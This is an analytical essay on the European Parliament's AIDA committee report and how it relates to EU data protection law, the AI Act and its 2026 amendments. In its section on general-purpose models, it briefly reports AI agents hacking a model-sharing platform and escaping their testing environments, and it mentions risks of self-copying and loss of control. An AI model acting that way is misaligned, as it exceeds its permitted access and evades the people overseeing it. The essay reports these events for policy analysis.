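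Business use of AI has grown much faster. Among companies with at least ten employees, Eurostat found that 8% used AI in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. The 7% from 2020 is not strictly comparable because that year's survey asked about fewer kinds of AI, but the jump after 2023 is too large for that to explain. It came as ChatGPT and similar tools made AI available to companies without their own specialists or data. In 2024 the Commission projected from earlier trends that only 17% of companies would use AI by 2030, but they passed that level in 2025.

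If the share of EU companies using AI keeps rising by 6.5 percentage points a year, as it did in 2025, it will be only a little above 50% in 2030. In 2025, 42% of Danish companies used AI, against about 5% in Romania. Whether the EU misses its target depends on how companies are counted. MEPs wrote that companies should take up cloud services, big data "and" AI, but under the law that set the Digital Decade targets, adopted in December 2022, a company counts if it uses at least one of the three. By that measure, about 55% of companies already qualified in 2023.

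The target of 5G coverage in all urban areas by 2030 was easy. In 2016 the Commission had set the same goal with a 2025 deadline, so members were giving governments five more years to meet it. Coverage also means only that a signal reaches an area, and much of Europe's 5G still relies on 4G equipment at its core.

Climate neutrality is the hardest target to assess. Members complained that data centres shared too little information for anyone to compare their environmental performance, and asked for open access to the main indicators. Since 2024, EU law has required larger data centres to report their energy and water use to a European database. This reporting helps with measurement, but the AI Continent plan's aim of at least tripling the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years makes the 2030 target harder to meet.

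### Powers the EU does not have

In paragraph 120, members admitted that the EU cannot legislate on some parts of the roadmap. National governments control schools, universities and most research budgets. The EU can fund projects and coordinate policy, but its treaties bar it from harmonising national education laws.

In his full draft, Voss wrote that governments needed to give up legislative powers over AI skills, and he asked for an EU law on the subject and compulsory AI courses in all schools. The committee asked instead for a "policy initiative" on skills and dropped the demand that AI courses be compulsory. It also replaced his call for governments to transfer cybersecurity powers to the EU with a request that they cooperate more.

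Only persuasion remained, and members cited the Lisbon agenda of 2000 as a precedent. In it, EU leaders pledged to make Europe the world's most competitive knowledge-based economy by 2010. The EU lacked the powers to force reforms, so governments agreed on common targets, reported their progress and compared results. Governments that fell behind faced criticism but no penalty.

The agenda missed its two main targets. Leaders wanted 70% of working-age people in employment, but the rate rose only from 62% in 2000 to 66% in 2008, before the financial crisis pushed it down again. They also wanted research and development spending to reach 3% of GDP, but it rose only from about 1.8% to 1.9%. In 2004, a review led by the former Dutch prime minister Wim Kok had already blamed slow progress on an overloaded agenda, poor coordination and a lack of political will. The Commission was more favourable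 in its own evaluation in 2010. It counted 18 million new jobs before the crisis and credited the agenda with building agreement on what reforms Europe needed, though it could not show how many of the jobs were due to the agenda.

Members knew of the criticism but still thought that the Lisbon strategy had guided EU policy for 20 years and kept up pressure on governments. For research spending, the method worked poorly, because peer pressure kept the target in place for two decades but the EU did not reach it. The AIDA report called on governments to honour their commitment to spend 3% of GDP on research, the same share they had promised to reach by 2010.

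### Data spaces and the GDPR

Data was the one area where the EU clearly had the power to legislate, and the groups disagreed most about how to use that power, though they all wanted European developers to have more data. Members supported a single European data space, made up of smaller ones for sectors such as health. A data space is a set of common rules and technical connections that lets organisations share data without handing it all to a central owner. Companies would share data voluntarily under fair contracts, and public bodies would release valuable data, ideally free of charge. Competition authorities would act against companies that hoarded data.

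Voss thought that this would not be enough without changes to the GDPR. Two of the law's principles were his main targets. Purpose limitation means that an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose may not freely use it for another, and data minimisation means that it may process only what it needs. Developers of machine-learning systems often want as much data as possible and cannot say in advance which patterns will prove useful. In his full draft, Voss also argued that:

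- consent rules and differing national interpretations delayed medical research
- strict data protection could leave developers with too little data and so make their systems more biased
- companies could not realistically assess the laws of every foreign country to which they sent data.

He called for a "limited revision" of the GDPR, but he wanted to replace or reinterpret central concepts of the law: purpose limitation, data minimisation, informed consent and the duty to inform people about how their data is used. A new chapter on health would have reduced the need for consent in research. Public bodies, alone or with private partners, could have trained AI for the public good on personal data unless people opted out.

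Voss proposed replacing data minimisation with "data sovereignty", which would let people decide for themselves how others use their data. This fits badly with the rest of his plan, because people cannot decide about uses they haven't been told about. The plan also faced a legal obstacle, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires organisations to process personal data only for "specified purposes", and Parliament cannot remove that requirement by amending the GDPR.

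In January 2022, the groups were still arguing over how AI rules should fit with the GDPR, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Damian Boeselager insists on need to fight against discrimination*. A month later, Voss listed data protection among the issues that kept causing disagreement, Agence Europe reported. Members from the left to the centre then insisted on removing his reform proposals, according to Bertuzzi.

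Boeselager's comments on the committee's text suggest that he blamed dominant platforms for the shortage of data, as he did for Europe's wider lag. On this view, weaker privacy rules might help the platforms most. He welcomed "strong language" on access to data for researchers and small companies. Voss had written that European developers "struggle with strict data protection rules", but committee members deleted those words and attributed the developers' difficulties to the incomplete single market.

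Members replaced his reforms with requests to apply the existing law better. They wanted national authorities to interpret the GDPR in the same way and have more technical staff. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which these authorities work together, should publish guidelines with a checklist for anonymising data. Members also wanted more research on ways to train AI without exposing personal data.

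For health data, something close to Voss's opt-out became law through a separate regulation, the European Health Data Space. The Commission proposed it on 3 May 2022, the day Parliament adopted the AIDA report, and it entered into force in March 2025. Researchers and companies will be able to apply for access to health data, in most cases from 2029, and patients can opt out.

The Commission reopened the wider dispute on 19 November 2025 with the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It would add Article 88c to the GDPR, confirming that a company may rely on "legitimate interest" to train AI on personal data. This legal ground does not require consent, but the company must weigh its interest against people's rights. People could always object, and companies would still have to limit the data they use, under the principle of data minimisation. The Commission also proposed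 narrowing the definition of personal data and letting AI developers keep some sensitive data that they had collected unintentionally and could not easily remove. The package took up several of Voss's complaints.

Members of Parliament were suspicious of the plan at a hearing on 26 January 2026. They questioned whether it would make the law clearer and how far American technology companies had influenced it, Caitlin Andrews reported in *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism*. According to heise online's *Digital "Omnibus"*, the social democrat Marina Kaljurand asked why processing personal data in an AI model should count as safer than processing it in other software. Even Voss was unsure that the draft would bring legal certainty, and he warned against rushing.

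The national governments went further and opposed adding Article 88c at all in a compromise text dated 15 April 2026, Agence Europe (2026) reported. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, had supported the article in February on condition that it came with safeguards. Without it, companies could still sometimes rely on legitimate interest under the existing GDPR to train AI on personal data, as the EDPB accepted in December 2024, but they would have to justify it case by case.

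## Regulation by risk and the link to the AI Act

The political groups fought over data protection, but they broadly agreed that AI law should follow a risk-based approach, in which the legal requirements for a system increase with the harm its use could cause. They based this approach on a particular view of what AI is.

### AI as a narrow tool

In the European Parliament's committee text, members call AI an umbrella term for techniques that often have little in common except that they work towards "human-defined objectives" with some autonomy. They distinguish two generations. In symbolic AI, the main approach until the 1990s, programmers wrote experts' knowledge into rules. In machine learning, which has dominated since the 2000s, a system finds patterns in large amounts of data, which makes it more powerful but harder to explain. Members still consider machine learning "no more than a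 tool that provides recommendations and predictions". They write that even a self-driving car combines several systems that each do one task.

The AIDA report placed superintelligence, meaning a machine that outperforms people in many areas, among the "hypothetical concepts" behind many fears of AI. Voss's draft had also mentioned machines that could "break free from human control" before dismissing the idea. The committee cut that phrase and softened his "significant doubts" to "doubts". Members wanted lawmakers to deal with harm already happening, such as racial and sex discrimination by systems that companies and authorities used without safeguards.

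If AI only does the task it is given, the danger comes mainly from the task. Software that ranks texts is harmless when it sorts film reviews, but it can keep people from getting jobs when an employer uses it to sort applications. Members therefore concluded in paragraph 96 that the risk lay in areas of application and not necessarily in the technology. They wanted strict legal safeguards for high-risk uses and, in many cases, only transparency rules for low-risk ones. Lawmakers would judge the risk by the concrete use and by how likely, severe and irreversible the harm could be.

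Voss had proposed much lighter rules. In the European Parliament's full first draft, he described the vast majority of AI systems as "almost or even completely risk-free" and wanted companies to regulate low-risk uses themselves. He also suggested exempting AI that one business sells to another, because companies can settle liability and other legal problems by contract. But such a contract doesn't protect people outside it, such as job applicants rejected by CV-sorting software that an employer bought from another company. Members dropped the exemption and added that small businesses might also need legal protection from dominant suppliers.

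Members made two smaller edits that had opposite effects. Voss was convinced that "it is not AI as a technology that should be regulated". Members changed "not" to "not always", which allowed for rules on the technology itself. Voss had also wanted to consider a system's complexity, autonomy and techniques when deciding whether it was high-risk. Members removed all of these, so their test depended almost entirely on how a system was used.

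### What the report could do to the Act

The Commission had proposed the AI Act a year before Parliament adopted the AIDA report. Members cited the proposal in their opening references, but a non-binding report could not amend it. In his full draft, Voss asked Parliament to handle broad digital laws only in temporary committees with the power to legislate, which AIDA lacked. His colleagues kept only a request to deal better with conflicts over who is responsible for such laws.

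Bertuzzi reported that colleagues accused Voss of linking the two files, and one passage in the draft supports them. Voss wrote that the requirement for training data to be "complete and free of errors" needed to be "revisited". That requirement came from Article 10 of the Commission's proposal, so he was asking AIDA to take sides on a pending bill. The committee deleted the demand and wrote only that error-free data was "very difficult or near impossible" to achieve.

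The officials who warned against exaggerating the link also had a good case. On most points where the report and the final Act agree, the Commission had taken the same position before the report did.

| Subject | AIDA committee, 2022 | Commission proposal, 2021 | AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Draw on the OECD's concepts | Similar to the OECD's, but tied to a list of techniques | Close to the OECD's, without the list (Article 3) |
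| High-risk systems | Judge by use and possible harm | Safety parts of regulated products, and a list of uses | Same two groups, with exemptions for minor tasks (Article 6) |
| Training data | Error-free data nearly impossible | "Free of errors and complete" | The same, but only "to the best extent possible" (Article 10) |
| Logs | Secure and accessible | Automatic | Automatic, kept for at least six months (Articles 12 and 19) |
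| Human intervention | "Stop buttons" | "Stop" button or similar | "Stop" button or similar (Article 14) |
| Checks before sale | Self-assessment, complemented by outside checks | Self-assessment for most listed uses | Self-assessment for most listed uses (Article 43) |
| Sandboxes | In favour | Optional for governments | At least one per country (Article 57) |
| Supervision | EU-wide coordination | Board of national authorities | Board, plus an AI Office within the Commission (Articles 64 and 65) |

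The report could have influenced only the points on which the final law differs from the proposal. On training data, Voss got roughly the change he wanted, but the national governments had already put "to the best extent possible" into their own negotiating position in December 2022. The definition of AI changed partly because the OECD revised its own in November 2023. The older OECD version referred to "human-defined objectives", as members did. The new one covers "explicit or implicit" objectives, as does the Act, so the legal definition no longer depends on a person having specified all of a system's objectives.

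Sandboxes are the most likely case of the AIDA report influencing the AI Act. In its position of June 2023, when Tudorache and Benifei were leading its negotiations, Parliament asked for a compulsory sandbox in every country. But the AIDA report had only supported sandboxes, and there is no direct evidence that the requirement came from the report. Members had made Voss's draft stricter. He wanted companies to experiment "outside the strict application of regulatory rules" and use the results to challenge existing laws, while the committee stressed supervised testing before a product goes on sale. Under the Act, companies in a sandbox that follow the authority's guidance in good faith avoid fines, but they must still pay for any damage they cause.

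The committee did not settle on one position about explainability. In paragraph 139 it accepts that some systems cannot be made explainable, but in paragraph 142 it wants a system's output and reasoning "always" to be comprehensible to humans. Article 13 of the Act requires less, only that a high-risk system be transparent enough for the people using it to interpret its output, even if nobody can follow how the system produced it.

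### Who pays for the harm

Authorities can fine companies under the AI Act, but the Act gives victims no general right to compensation. AIDA members had addressed compensation separately. For high-risk systems, they wanted compulsory insurance for operators and strict liability, under which a victim need not prove that anyone was careless. For other AI, operators would be liable only if they were at fault, but courts would presume fault unless the operator showed that it had taken proper care. The scheme closely followed Voss's draft and an October 2020 resolution, for which he had also been rapporteur.

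In September 2022 the Commission proposed a more modest AI Liability Directive. It did not include strict liability, so victims would generally still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Once a victim had shown fault, courts could have presumed that the fault had caused the system's harmful output. Voss became Parliament's rapporteur for this proposal too.

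The Commission withdrew the directive in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). When Parliament debated AI on 22 October 2026, Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed the national governments, saying that there had been "big reluctance" in the Council and no prospect of an early agreement (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

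AIDA members suggested extending the legal definition of a product to include software, and the revised Product Liability Directive does this for products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers will have to pay for injury, damaged property and lost data caused by defects, even if they were not careless. But the directive does not cover discrimination, the harm that AIDA members considered already proven, so a loan applicant turned down by a biased system cannot claim under it.

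Socialists and Greens now want the withdrawn directive back. Benifei argued in an interview for Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) that fines can punish a company without compensating anyone, while victims still struggle to prove fault and causation when a system makes its own decisions. The Swedish conservative Arba Kokalari replied in the October debate that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, as Stanciuc reported. Most of that rulebook is about preventing harm, so her reply does not answer Benifei's point about compensation.

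### Facial recognition

The groups had good reason to keep facial recognition out of the AIDA report, because the subject had divided Parliament. In October 2021, a resolution on policing that called for a ban on automated recognition of people in public spaces passed by only 377 votes to 248. AIDA members listed that resolution among their references but did not repeat its demand. They also replaced "facial recognition" with "image recognition" as an example of a narrow task. In paragraph 87 they wrote that using AI to acquire biometric data could be harmful or beneficial, and their five paragraphs on law enforcement do not mention facial recognition.

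In June 2023 Parliament voted for the AI Act to ban "real-time" remote biometric identification completely. This technology uses cameras and software to identify people in a crowd as they pass. The EPP had tried to add exceptions for cases such as missing persons and terrorist threats, but lost the vote. The national governments also wanted exceptions for the police, and the final compromise of December 2023 was much closer to their position.

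Article 5 bans the police from using real-time identification in public spaces except to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to locate suspects in 16 kinds of serious crime. A court or independent authority must approve each use beforehand, but in urgent cases the police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. They face looser rules when they search recorded footage, which the Act treats as a high-risk use. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, also lists bans on indiscriminately collecting face images from the internet or security cameras to build databases, and on emotion recognition at work and in schools.

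The Act contains a stronger prohibition than anything in the AIDA report, but it also lists cases in which the police are exempt from it. Both the prohibition and the exemptions follow the use-based approach, under which the same software can be banned, high-risk or barely regulated depending on who uses it, where and when.

### Models without a fixed use

That approach works less well for a general-purpose model, which can do many tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The Act classifies a system largely by its "intended purpose", but the developer of such a model may have no particular purpose in mind. If lawmakers count only stated purposes, the developer escapes most duties, and a small company that builds a hiring tool on the model must answer for training data it has never seen. If they count every possible use, almost any large model becomes high-risk.

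AIDA members could have foreseen the problem, because OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could already translate, summarise, answer questions and write simple code. That range of abilities hardly fits the committee's picture of AI as a narrow tool. Members did recognise a related weakness in paragraph 86, where they warned that slow lawmaking pushes politicians towards regulating "use cases already in the market".

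Parliament and the Council added Chapter V to the Act to cover general-purpose models. According to *AI Act* (2025), a guide from the European Parliament's research service, the law now regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with "systemic risk", must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

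The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The amount of computing is easy to measure but only a rough guide to capability, because developers find ways to get more out of the same amount. The Commission can therefore also designate models on other grounds. Recital 110, in the Act's introduction, lists risks including cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and problems in controlling models whose behaviour departs from human intent. Two years earlier, AIDA members had treated such fears as mostly speculative.

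These risks became much more concrete in 2026. In the summer, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, Stanciuc reported, and by October the Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by agents. An agent chooses many of its own steps, so it can do harm while working on a task that doesn't seem high-risk. Hacking is also not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and policing.

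According to Soares, the German Green Sergey Lagodinsky pointed in the October debate to reports of agents escaping from their testing environments. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts most research and testing before a product reaches the market, which may be when such an escape happens. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who had sat on AIDA, wants a new liability law to cover testing and development too.

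The use-based rules still make sense for credit scoring or CV sorting, where a company applies AI to a known decision about a known group of people. The AIDA committee wrongly assumed that all AI worked like this.

### Delays, and Voss's new position

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules were due to apply in stages. On 19 November 2025, alongside its proposed changes to the GDPR, the Commission proposed postponing many of them. A major reason was that the technical standards companies can follow to show that they comply were late. Europe's standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service, and published the first standard for the Act only in October 2026.

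Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, has been in force since 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It changed the timetable as follows.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, in effect |
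| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one sandbox in each country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

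The Act's rules for high-risk uses, which are the part closest to the AIDA report's approach, will therefore not apply before December 2027. Its rules for general-purpose models, which the AIDA committee did not foresee, already apply.

The amendment also stopped the high-risk rules from applying directly to machinery. The Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into separate legislation on machines. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, warn about the gap this leaves, using the example of a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a worker stepping out. No record shows whether the sensors or the training data were to blame. AIDA members had wanted logs for high-risk AI to make such faults easier to identify.

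Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment for changing too little. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly buy time. She is right that most of the duties remain, although for machinery the amendment does more than delay them.

Voss has moved towards stricter control. Soares reported that in the October 2026 debate he proposed international inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also wanted mandatory testing before AI systems enter the market, notification of incidents, and liability rules. He had previously argued only for the liability rules. His 2021 draft warned that burdensome checks before sale could make AI companies unviable, and saw no need to rewrite the law "to prevent intelligent machines from taking over".
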